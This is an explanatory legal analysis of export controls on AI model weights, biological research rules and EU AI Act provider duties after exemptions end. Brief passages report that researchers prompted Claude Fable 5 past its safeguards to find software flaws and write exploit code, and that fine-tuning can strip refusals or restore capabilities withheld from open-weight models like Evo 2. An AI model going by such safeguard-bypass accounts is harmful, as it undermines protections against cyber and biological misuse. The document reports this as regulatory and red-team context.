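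In these rules, software means programs, and technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing recipe. The military rules call similar information technical data. Weights don't clearly belong to either class. A program loads them to run, so they look like part of the software, but they are also information that a company needs to build its product. How they are classified can decide whether the rules apply, because Commerce's rules don't cover information outside the definition of technology.

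Most entries describe what an item can do or which equipment it serves. For example, an entry that Commerce added in 2021 covers software that is designed for DNA synthesisers and can design and build working genetic elements. A model that generates DNA sequences but isn't designed for a synthesiser would probably fall outside that entry, even if a customer later sends the sequences to one.

### The American exclusions for publication and research

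The Commerce Department's export rules don't cover unclassified technology or software that its owner has published. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the online federal code (eCFR), defines publishing as making something available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. An open-weight model that anyone may download and pass on is therefore outside the rules, even if its developer would have needed a licence to email the same file to a customer abroad.

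A developer can lose the exclusion for published material by releasing a model under a research-only licence. If a laboratory gives its weights only to approved academics and forbids them to share the file, it hasn't published the weights. A licence that lets anyone redistribute the file but bars commercial use is harder to classify, because it restricts how the file is used, not who can receive it. A developer who adds restrictions for safety may take on export-control obligations that it would have avoided by releasing the weights without them.

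The publication exclusion has exceptions. Some encryption software remains controlled after publication, and so do files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun. The gun exception deliberately covers dangerous files even when they are free online. Commerce could write a similar exception for some kinds of model weights, though it would have the same difficulty recalling copies people already have.

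The exclusion for fundamental research applies to work before publication. It covers science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, as long as they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Research done in a company can qualify. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information, and a university may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent.

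The export exclusion for fundamental research ends once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep the results restricted or proprietary, according to a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Suppose a laboratory trains a model in March and intends to publish it, but in June the university decides to license the weights to one company. The model becomes subject to the export rules in June, while the development-phase exemption under the EU AI Act would last until someone supplied the system or put it into service, perhaps a year later. The decision that ends the export exclusion may be recorded only in the minutes of a licensing meeting.

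If the restrictions expire or the parties remove them, the results qualify as fundamental research again. But the exclusion covers only what the research produces. If a company lends the laboratory controlled data for training, the data stays controlled, even if the laboratory is free to publish its findings.

The State Department's research exemption is narrower than Commerce's and applies to research at accredited American universities and colleges. According to Stony Brook University's compliance guidance, accepting restrictions on publication ends the exemption, as does taking federal money that comes with specific controls on access to the results. A company laboratory that qualifies under Commerce's rules may not qualify under the State Department's.

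### The EU's test for basic research

The EU's dual-use regulation, 2021/821, has a similar exception based on a different test. Its controls on technology don't apply to information in the public domain or to "basic scientific research", which it defines as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and not primarily aimed at a specific practical goal.

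The American test depends on whether the researchers intend to publish, while the European test depends on the purpose of their work. A laboratory in Lyon that studies how neural networks represent grammar could keep its results secret and still qualify for the EU exemption, but a laboratory in Ohio that kept the same results secret would lose the American exclusion. If both laboratories instead built a tool to detect cracks in turbine blades and intended to publish it, the American team would be covered throughout the project. The French team could rely only on the public-domain exception, because its aim is practical, and that exception starts when the information becomes public.

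The EU's note on technology includes an exception for basic research. Its note on software doesn't, though it exempts published software and some ordinary retail products. If weights count as software, a European laboratory can't use the basic-research exception to send a listed model to a partner in Brazil before publication. This seldom matters for models that aren't on the list. The EU's September 2025 update to the list added quantum computers and chip-making equipment, but no entry specifically for AI weights. An unlisted item can still need authorisation if, for example, the exporter knows it is meant for chemical weapons or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

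The EU's definition of the public domain is somewhat broader for licensed models, because copyright restrictions alone don't remove an item from it. This helps a developer only if copyright protects model weights, which is unsettled.

### The control on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department gave model weights their own export-control entry for the first time. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion created entry 4E091, which classed weights as technology and covered those of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials would normally refuse a licence to export these weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains, but exporters could send them without a licence to companies from 17 allied countries and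 Taiwan, under security conditions.

The AI Diffusion Rule covered model weights produced outside the United States on advanced American-controlled chips. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes a note that foreign weights stayed covered after fine-tuning or compression, so a company couldn't have escaped the control by adapting a covered model to a civilian task.

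Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms that the entry didn't cover models whose weights are freely available to the public. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Excluding public weights was sensible for a rule about foreign access, since banning the export of something everyone can download achieves little. But it meant that a developer could end the government's control over a very capable model by publishing its weights.

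In the rule's introduction, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS justified the rule partly by warning that a model trained on chemical or biological data could make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical or biological weapons. The computing threshold was poorly suited to this risk, because specialised biological models are usually much smaller than the largest chatbots.

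On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply it. The weights control stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although many accounts date its end to this announcement. Pillsbury, a law firm, warned exporters that the control was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. A company that sent covered weights to a customer in India without a licence in 2026 was probably breaking a rule that the government had publicly promised not to enforce.

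### A licence requirement that lasted 18 days

On 12 June 2026 Commerce controlled two models without using that entry. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected partners for defensive security work. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

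Commerce has long used such "is-informed" letters to tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce sends them fairly regularly to chip exporters whose products might reach weapons programmes in China. This letter was broader than earlier ones. The two models had been under no export restriction before it arrived, and nobody outside the company could have looked up the new restriction.

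The letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions two steps in the letter's reasoning. First, the letter treated the model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. Second, it didn't name any listed item that the model was needed to develop, produce or use, although the legal definition of technology depends on that link.

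The other issue is the treatment of remote access as an export. Customers use these models through an interface that sends questions to Anthropic's servers and returns answers, while the weights stay on the servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software over the internet isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Even the January 2025 rule didn't restrict such access in its conditions for approved data centres. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.

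Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to find unknown security flaws gave the government a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. That worry would justify restricting particular countries better than it would justify restricting someone such as a Canadian accountant. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

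On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the whole requirement, leaving both legal questions unresolved. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the withdrawal letter as covering exports, re-exports and transfers inside a country.

### The position in late 2026

The Commerce Department formally removed the entry for closed model weights on 19 November 2026 through a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule describes the January 2025 framework as never enforced. Closed weights that count as software or technology are now EAR99 unless another entry fits.

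Under the same rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 chips by the White House's earlier estimate that 26.9 million units equal about 1,700 advanced chips. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later, so equipment that the exporter shipped lawfully can come to need a licence.

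This rule limits who can train or run a large model but does not restrict the finished model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a good chokepoint because governments can count them and customers can't copy them, but controlling chips doesn't help trace a model that already exists.

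The White House's voluntary process for reviewing new models leaves out open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, so it doesn't fill the gap for published models. The government also doesn't plan to publish the framework. Commerce can still send is-informed letters. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could also set a public threshold for worrying models, using the temporary class on its control list for items whose permanent classification is undecided. Developers could then read the rule before releasing a model.

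### How an item leaves military control

Suppose a defence contractor trains a model to predict wear in fighter-jet engines and wants to sell it to airlines. Under ITAR, the buyer's intended use of an item after export isn't enough by itself to determine whether the item is military. The contractor still has to show that the model doesn't belong on the United States Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items.

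Some entries on that list name an item directly. Others cover whatever is "specially designed" for a military purpose, which has a technical meaning in two parts. The first part catches an item if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for reaching the performance or function that the entry describes. It also catches parts and software for use in or with a military item. The second part releases some of those parts and software again. The releases that matter most for a model are these:

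- The State Department has already ruled that the item belongs under Commerce's rules.
- The item has the same function and performance as one in production for use in a product that isn't on the list, and an equivalent form.
- The developers knew while building it that it was for both military and civilian products.
- They built it as a general-purpose item, with no particular product in mind.

The last two depend on documents from the time of development. A contractor whose 2023 project plan mentions both fighters and airliners may be able to release its engine model. A contractor that thought of airlines only after its Air Force contract ended can't, and a statement written afterwards about the engineers' intentions won't help. The EU AI Act's scientific-use exemption also depends on the developers' original purpose.

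A contractor unsure which department controls its model can ask the State Department for a formal ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. The application describes the model's origin, funding, function, performance, and sales history or expected market, with supporting documents. The State Department consults the Defense and Commerce Departments before it decides. If it hasn't decided after 45 days, the applicant can ask for faster processing. A careful company treats the model as military until the ruling arrives.

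A favourable ruling transfers control of the model to the Commerce Department, which has its own entries for less sensitive military items. These can still need a licence for most countries. Commerce can also issue classifications, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's scope rules an exporter may not rely on one as proof that the item falls under Commerce, because only the State Department's ruling establishes that.

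The engine model can remain subject to export controls because of its training data, even if its software qualifies for release. Maintenance manuals and test results for a fighter engine are technical data, and the "specially designed" releases don't apply to them. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. If an airline engineer in Singapore could extract the engine's temperature limits by questioning the model, giving the engineer access could release technical data to a foreign person, just as handing over the manual would.

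No published rule treats every model trained on controlled data as controlled. The better test is probably whether the model's weights or answers disclose the data. A model that only outputs "replace within 200 hours" discloses far less than a chatbot trained on the manuals. But the contractor would have to show that the model doesn't disclose controlled data, and testing can't prove that no question will ever extract a controlled fact. Retraining the civilian version on airline data is often simpler.

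Building the model into a larger product doesn't remove military control either. ITAR generally has no minimum share below which military content stops counting. Commerce's rules are more lenient, and usually don't cover foreign software that contains controlled American software if the American part is worth no more than 25% of the total, or 10% for a few sanctioned countries. The same percentages apply to foreign technology "drawn from" controlled American technology, after a one-off report to BIS. That percentage seems hard to calculate for a set of weights, because training mixes every source into the same numbers.

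### Biological research rules and computer models

American rules on dangerous biology govern experiments, mainly through the government's power over funding. In May 2024, the White House science office published a policy that would replace several older ones starting in May 2025. It applied to federal agencies and the institutions they fund, so it largely did not cover companies that used only private money.

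The policy divided the work into two categories:

- Category 1 covered work with listed dangerous pathogens and toxins that could reasonably be expected to have one of nine results, such as making an agent spread more easily, resist treatment or escape detection.
- Category 2 covered work expected to give a pathogen the potential to cause a pandemic, or to increase that potential, and work that would bring back an extinct one.

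The lead scientist had to assess each project and refer any that seemed to qualify to the institution's review committee. If the committee agreed, it weighed the risks against the benefits and drew up a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency then decided whether the work could go ahead, and Category 2 projects also needed a department-level review.

The policy treated computer models much more lightly than laboratory work. It encouraged institutions to watch for models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin, but didn't require them to review such models. A team therefore needed approval to modify a listed virus in a laboratory, but not to train a model on the genomes of listed viruses. The difference is partly justified, because a model only produces predictions, and somebody still has to make the organism before it can infect anyone. But nobody can recall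 a model's weights once they are published, whereas a laboratory accident can be contained.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes an agent more harmful or more transmissible, in countries such as China and Iran. It also ordered a pause in such research elsewhere until a new policy was in place. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a revision or replacement. Institutions have to check the terms of each grant to find their duties, and the applicable policy may differ between a project that began in 2024 and one that began later.

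The order was narrower on software than the 2024 policy. It defined the dangerous work as research on an infectious agent or toxin and didn't mention computer models. It also called for a strategy for research without federal funding, which is the main gap in a system that works through grants.

### Evo 2 and a voluntary omission

The biological model Evo 2 is an example of what developers can do when no rule requires anything of them. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released it in February 2025 with Nvidia and several universities, and anyone can download the weights. The model learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, much as a chatbot learns from text. It can predict whether a mutation is likely to be harmful or propose new sequences.

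The developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. They then checked that the model was poor at predicting and generating such viruses. This was a sensible precaution, and it did little to reduce the model's usefulness for the work they had in mind, such as interpreting mutations in human genes.

Later tests by other researchers found that the protection was partial. The model regained some of the missing ability after further training on the kind of data the developers had left out. Safeguards in open-weight models generally have this weakness, because anyone who has the weights can continue the training. The tests measured predictions on a computer and did not show that anyone could use the model to make a dangerous virus.

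The January 2025 control on model weights wouldn't have covered Evo 2, although models trained on biological sequences were one of the government's stated worries. Evo 2's weights were public, and its training used too little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per unit of data, so Evo 2, with 40 billion weights, needed about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2% of the threshold. The 2024 biology policy would at most have encouraged a review. No American export control or dual-use research rule therefore covers the transfer of Evo 2 from research into a company's product, and the main safeguard depends on the developers' own judgement.

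### One model by three routes

Suppose an American university uses a federal grant to train a model that designs enzymes for washing powder. The training data includes no military or otherwise controlled data, and the model's weights don't match any entry on the Commerce Department's control list. The university could publish the model, sell it to a company in Ohio or sell it to one in Brazil. The table also includes a European university with the same model, and a version trained on military technical data that the weights might disclose.

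| Rule | Published free | Sold at home | Sold abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's export rules | Outside the rules if anyone may pass the weights on | Covered, but normally no licence; check access by staff from embargoed countries | Covered as EAR99; check the country, buyer and end use |
| EU dual-use regulation, for the European university | Outside the controls on listed items | Normally free to move within the EU | Authorisation only if a listed item or a dangerous end use is involved |
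| ITAR, for the version with military data | Needs government approval first | No export licence for American buyers, but their foreign staff need authorisation | Needs a licence |
| Federal biology rules | Cover the funded experiments, not the release | Cover the funded experiments, not the sale | Cover the funded experiments, not the sale |

Under export law, publication is the easiest route for the ordinary version, although it gives the most people access. AlphaFold 3's developers were more cautious and gave the weights only to approved academics, but that counts less clearly as publication than an unrestricted upload would. For the military version, a private sale to an American company is easier than publication.

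None of the entries in the table covers whether the enzymes work or whether the washing powder irritates skin. If the company in Ohio adapts the model to choose doses for patients, it takes on duties under medical-device law, but the export classification stays the same. If it then sells the same dosing software to a customer in Brazil, American export law requires it to check the buyer but not to provide new medical evidence.

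### Whether any of this produces evidence of safety

Critics of relying on export law argue that it determines who may receive an item but produces no evidence that the item is safe for civilian use. The ordinary licensing process supports their argument. An exporter reports what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. An official who approves the sale of a face recognition system to a friendly government has assessed that government but may not know how often the system misidentifies people.

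The June 2026 letter is the best counterexample, because the restrictions on Fable 5 ended after a round of testing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted the model to find software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards.

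An export restriction led to a safety test and a change in a civilian product. But the test covered only one way of misusing the model for hacking. It didn't measure whether Fable 5 gives correct legal advice or treats job applicants fairly. The new classifier also made the product slightly worse for ordinary programmers by blocking more harmless requests. The regulations didn't require this testing. It came out of negotiations with one company, so the maker of the next model can't tell from the published rules which tests would satisfy the government.

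The January 2025 rule would have required evidence more systematically, but the evidence would have been about security rather than performance. Approved data centres would have had to store covered model weights on dedicated devices, limit how fast anyone could extract information from them, and pass a yearly outside security check. Passing would have shown that the weights were hard to steal, but would have given an insurer or a hospital that wanted to use the model no information about its error rate.

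Biological reviews come closest to a safety assessment, since a committee has to consider what could go wrong and how to prevent it. These reviews cover laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse of the results. A later developer could learn from the review file that a model's training data included dangerous sequences, but not whether a diagnostic tool built on the model works on patients.

The critics are therefore right about fitness for civilian use, but their claim about safety in general is too broad. They also overlook how useful the paperwork is to an investigator. A jurisdiction ruling identifies a model as a former military item, and the documents behind a "specially designed" claim record what its developers intended and when. For the fighter-engine model, these records may be the only dated account of its origin that an airline can ask to see. The airline would still have to test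 the model on its own engines.

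## Who must comply after an exemption ends, and with what evidence

When a system leaves an exemption, most of the AI Act's duties fall on whoever counts as its provider from then on. Working out what that provider must do means establishing when somebody first supplied or used the system, classifying the use, identifying the provider and then checking the evidence. The last step is usually the hardest, because a team that expected to stay exempt had little reason to keep the records a regulator would need.

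### Fix the date and form of the exit

The relevant date is when a finished system is first sold or first used for real work. Handing over only a model's weights probably doesn't count, unless the model is general-purpose. Contracts, invoices and server logs normally show the date. If a hospital sends its voice model's weights to an insurer in March and the insurer scores its first caller in September, the duties that apply to the scoring system depend on the September date.

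*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, moved several of the Act's dates. The current timetable follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans, including the one on inferring emotions at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models (models already on the market have until 2 August 2027) |
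| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, insurance and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
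| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Article 25, which can make a new company responsible for an existing system, is in the postponed part of the Act. Until December 2027, a company that turns a harmless system into a recruitment tool doesn't take on a high-risk provider's duties by doing so.

### Classify the use

The bans come first, because documentation can't make a banned use lawful. A use that isn't banned can still be high-risk. The AI may be, or be a safety component of, a regulated product that an outside body has to assess, or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III.

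In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission says that a system stays on the list even if a person approves every result, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. It also says that a provider must assess the system's intended use before first supplying it, and can't wait to see what customers do with it.

A listed system can still avoid high-risk status if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Software that turns a recruiter's list of skills into a job description qualifies for this exception, but software that decides which skills the job needs doesn't. No system that profiles people qualifies. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons before supplying the system and must register the system in an EU database. The exception may be narrower than many providers expect,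 according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. It doesn't appear to have adopted them by early December. Even the final version won't bind the courts, but national authorities will probably use it as their starting point, so a company that disagrees with it should record its reasons.

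### Identify the provider

Often the ordinary definition is enough, as it is for the insurer that builds the hospital's weights into its own scoring software. Article 25(1) is for companies that take over a system already on the market or in service. Such a company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
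- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the first provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then uses the tool to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together, these changes probably make the retailer the provider.

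Schnurr also lists smaller changes that are much harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it every year on recent applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the tool's underlying language model. Any of these could change who gets a job, and how they are classified depends largely on what the first assessment covered. A vendor that plans for yearly retraining spares its customers a later dispute but has more to test at the start.

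A system that comes out of exempt work usually has no first assessment. Without one, nobody can check whether a change to an army's drone software, for example, was "foreseen". The new provider therefore has to assess the whole system, not just the change.

The third route in Article 25(1) is the most likely to apply to such a system, but it requires that somebody has already placed the system on the market or put it into service. A city council that takes over a laboratory's finished tool might argue that laboratory use doesn't meet this condition, but the argument is weak because the exemptions themselves describe research and military systems as "put into service". If it succeeded, the council might not be a provider under either rule, since it had developed nothing. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification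 among those the Commission is preparing, and they could settle this question.

If a company gives all its staff a general-purpose chatbot and the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs, Schnurr finds it unclear whether anyone has changed the chatbot's purpose. Too low a threshold for a change of purpose would turn many ordinary employers into providers. An AI agent might also start comparing candidates without being assigned to recruitment. The third route fits that case badly because it assumes that somebody chose the new purpose.

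### When changing a general-purpose model makes someone its provider

A company that retrains a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model, with duties separate from those for any system built on it. The Commission issued guidelines on this on 18 July 2025 (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Whether a change is significant is a case-by-case judgement, but the Commission generally presumes it is if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

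Suppose a university trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a company then trains it further with 1.2 × 10²⁴:

- The threshold is one third of 3 × 10²⁴, which is 1 × 10²⁴.
- The company used 1.2 × 10²⁴, or 40% of the original computation.
- It is therefore presumed to be the provider of the modified model.

The company's duties cover only its own contribution. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the company's documentation, summary of training data and copyright policy need to cover only the data and computation it added. A company that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission. Those requirements don't apply here because the two rounds of training total 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵.

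If the company doesn't know how much computation the university used, perhaps because the figure is confidential, it uses a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The lower figure, about 3.3 × 10²², can be far stricter than the normal rule. For example, a modification of 5 × 10²² operations exceeds it, even though that is less than 2% of the university's training run and well below the normal threshold. A company that takes over a research model should therefore ask for the original figure in writing.

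Very few companies will reach either threshold. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. To reach the example's threshold of 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a company would have to train the same model on nearly 3 trillion more tokens.

One can object that computation is a poor measure of danger. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with weapons while using far less computation than the threshold. Under its wording, the Commission could still treat that as a significant change, but a company can't easily predict when it would. In the rule's favour, a developer can calculate its computation in advance, and anyone who builds a high-risk system on the altered model has full duties for that system. The gap mainly concerns altered models that someone publishes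 without building a system.

A company can also become responsible for a model it hasn't retrained. Under the guidelines, if the original developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use in other companies' products, whoever builds the model into a system and supplies that system there counts as the model's provider. If a start-up in Munich ignored an American laboratory's "not for use in the EU" clause, for example, it would have to document the model and summarise training data it has never seen. Without such a clause, the laboratory would normally remain responsible for the model.

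It is harder to tell who must comply when a licence only partly excludes the EU. Meta doesn't license Llama 4 to people and companies based in the EU, but its terms allow people there to use products that others build with the model. Since the terms let the model reach people in the EU this way, they probably don't shift Meta's duties to the company that makes the product.

### The voice model at a recruitment agency

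Suppose a recruitment agency in Lyon obtains the hospital's voice model in January 2028. It builds the weights into software that scores recorded interviews for signs of depression, and in March it scores its first real applicant. That first use is the relevant exit from the exemption, when both the bans and the duties for listed high-risk uses apply.

The project should end at classification, because the Act bans inferring emotions in the workplace from biometric data such as a voice. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the Commission reads the ban as binding employers who use such systems and as applying from recruitment to dismissal. The Commission interprets the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. A system meant to detect burnout or depression at work remains banned, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding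 the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025).

The agency could reply that depression is an illness, not an emotion. The European Commission's 2026 draft lends this argument some support, because it says that identifying whether a person is sick isn't emotion recognition. But that remark explains why physical states such as pain and fatigue are excluded, whereas the earlier guidelines deal with depression by name. Neither document is binding, so a court could still side with the agency. The agency would be unwise to rely on such a ruling, though, because fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

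Even if the agency won the argument, it would still have the high-risk duties, because its software evaluates job candidates. The software may also be high-risk as biometric categorisation. The draft's example is a system that infers the stage of a patient's disease from their walk, and inferring depression from a voice is much the same. The agency would be the provider because it built the software and uses it under its own name. The one-third rule wouldn't apply, since the voice model isn't general-purpose.

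The result would be similar if the agency had bought a finished product that a spin-off sells to clinics. If the product was already high-risk, using it on applicants would be a substantial modification, because it would change the purpose the spin-off assessed. If it wasn't, that use would make it high-risk. Either way, the agency would become the provider, and the ban would probably still apply.

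An insurer may use the same model on its customers. The ban covers workplaces and education, and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions as an example outside it. The insurer's system is still high-risk if it helps to price life or health insurance, and the draft also classes emotion recognition on customers' calls as high-risk. An insurer that first uses such a system after 2 December 2027 therefore needs the full set of evidence.

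### Sort the evidence

The provider of a high-risk system must have its technical documentation ready before the system is first supplied or used. Annex IV of the Act lists the required contents. The table sorts the main items for a system that began in exempt work.

| Evidence | Can the new provider produce it afterwards? | What to do about a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and error rates | Yes | Test on the people the system will assess |
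| Risk analysis | Yes | Analyse the new use, not the original study |
| Instructions and human oversight | Yes | Write them for the new users and try them out |
| Consent or another legal basis for the training data | Often not | Ask people again, or retrain without their data |
| Origin of the data | Often only in part | Get the original team's files, or retrain on documented data |
| Design records | In part | Reconstruct them from code and interviews, and say so |
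| Classified material | Only if its owner agrees | Ask for a summary that can be released, or replace the component |

Tests are simple in principle but can be expensive. To know which callers actually have depression, the insurer has to recruit volunteers who make a call and also see a clinician. If 5% of 1,000 volunteers have depression, the test includes only 50 cases. Suppose half of those speak German and the model finds 20 of the 25. Its true detection rate for German speakers could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 93%, a range too wide to show that it works as well for them as for other callers.

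Testing for bias also requires sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnic origin. The amended Act lets providers use such data if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be adequate, as long as they restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, but they still need the underlying information.

Missing consent is much harder to fix. The patients volunteered for psychiatric research, and an insurer's test results can't show that they agreed to anything else. If the hospital can still identify them, it can ask for their consent to the new use. If some refuse, the reliable remedy is to train a new model without their recordings, because further training on other people's voices doesn't reliably remove what the model learned from theirs. If the hospital destroyed the link between names and recordings,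 data protection law may no longer require consent for the reuse, but nobody can contact the patients to ask.

The insurer can't rely on the hospital alone to deal with the problem. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a company using someone else's model should carry out an appropriate check on whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. If the developer did, the company's own use may also be unlawful, unless the model is truly anonymous.

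The insurer must also document where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Ethics applications, data access agreements and the hospital's description of the recordings often contain this information. Descent tests may identify a parent model, but not the people in its training data. If these records are gone, the insurer can train a replacement on data it can document and keep the hospital's model only as a laboratory benchmark.

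Design records explain why the developers chose particular data, features and thresholds. A new provider can recover part of this from the code's history and by interviewing the people who wrote it. The provider should give the date it actually wrote this account, because an account written in 2028 is a reconstruction of what the team thought in 2025. If nobody remembers the reason for a choice, the provider can test the alternatives and write a new justification. That is acceptable for a threshold, which is easy to change, but less satisfactory for the selection of patients.

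Classified records matter most in the dispute over whether military systems get their first civilian assessment too late. The Act's procedure for secret files applies only when police or migration authorities are the providers of certain high-risk systems. The documentation stays on their premises, and inspectors with security clearance read it there. The procedure doesn't oblige a defence ministry to open its files to a company that wants to sell the same software to a city. The company can ask the ministry for an unclassified summary of the data and known failures. If the ministry refuses, the company has to replace the part it can't document or give up the high-risk use.

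When a company takes over a finished system through one of the routes in Article 25(1), the first provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The European Union spelled out these duties in the July 2026 amendment and added fines for breaking them. But the duties don't apply if the first provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Researchers who follow Wernick and Meding's advice to state this when they publish therefore also avoid the duties, which leaves the next provider with less evidence.

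An insurer that received only the model's weights hasn't taken over a system, so it has to rely on Article 25(4), which requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access it will provide. This appears to cover the hospital once the insurer builds the model into its scoring software, even though the handover may have triggered no duty. The rule exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the hospital had published the voice model under such a licence, the insurer couldn't demand any records. A buyer is better off listing the documents it needs before it signs, while the hospital still has a reason to look for them.

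For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an outsider may never notice a missing record. Biometric systems are the exception. A provider of emotion recognition software must have a notified body assess it unless the provider has fully applied the official technical standards. So the insurer's voice system could need an outside check that a CV-ranking tool would not.

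### Which systems escape through the transition rule

Under the Act's amended Article 111(2), the duties don't apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market or in service on the relevant date, unless somebody later makes significant changes to its design. An insurer that starts scoring callers in December 2026, a year before the December 2027 deadline, could therefore use its system indefinitely without a conformity assessment if nobody significantly changes the design.

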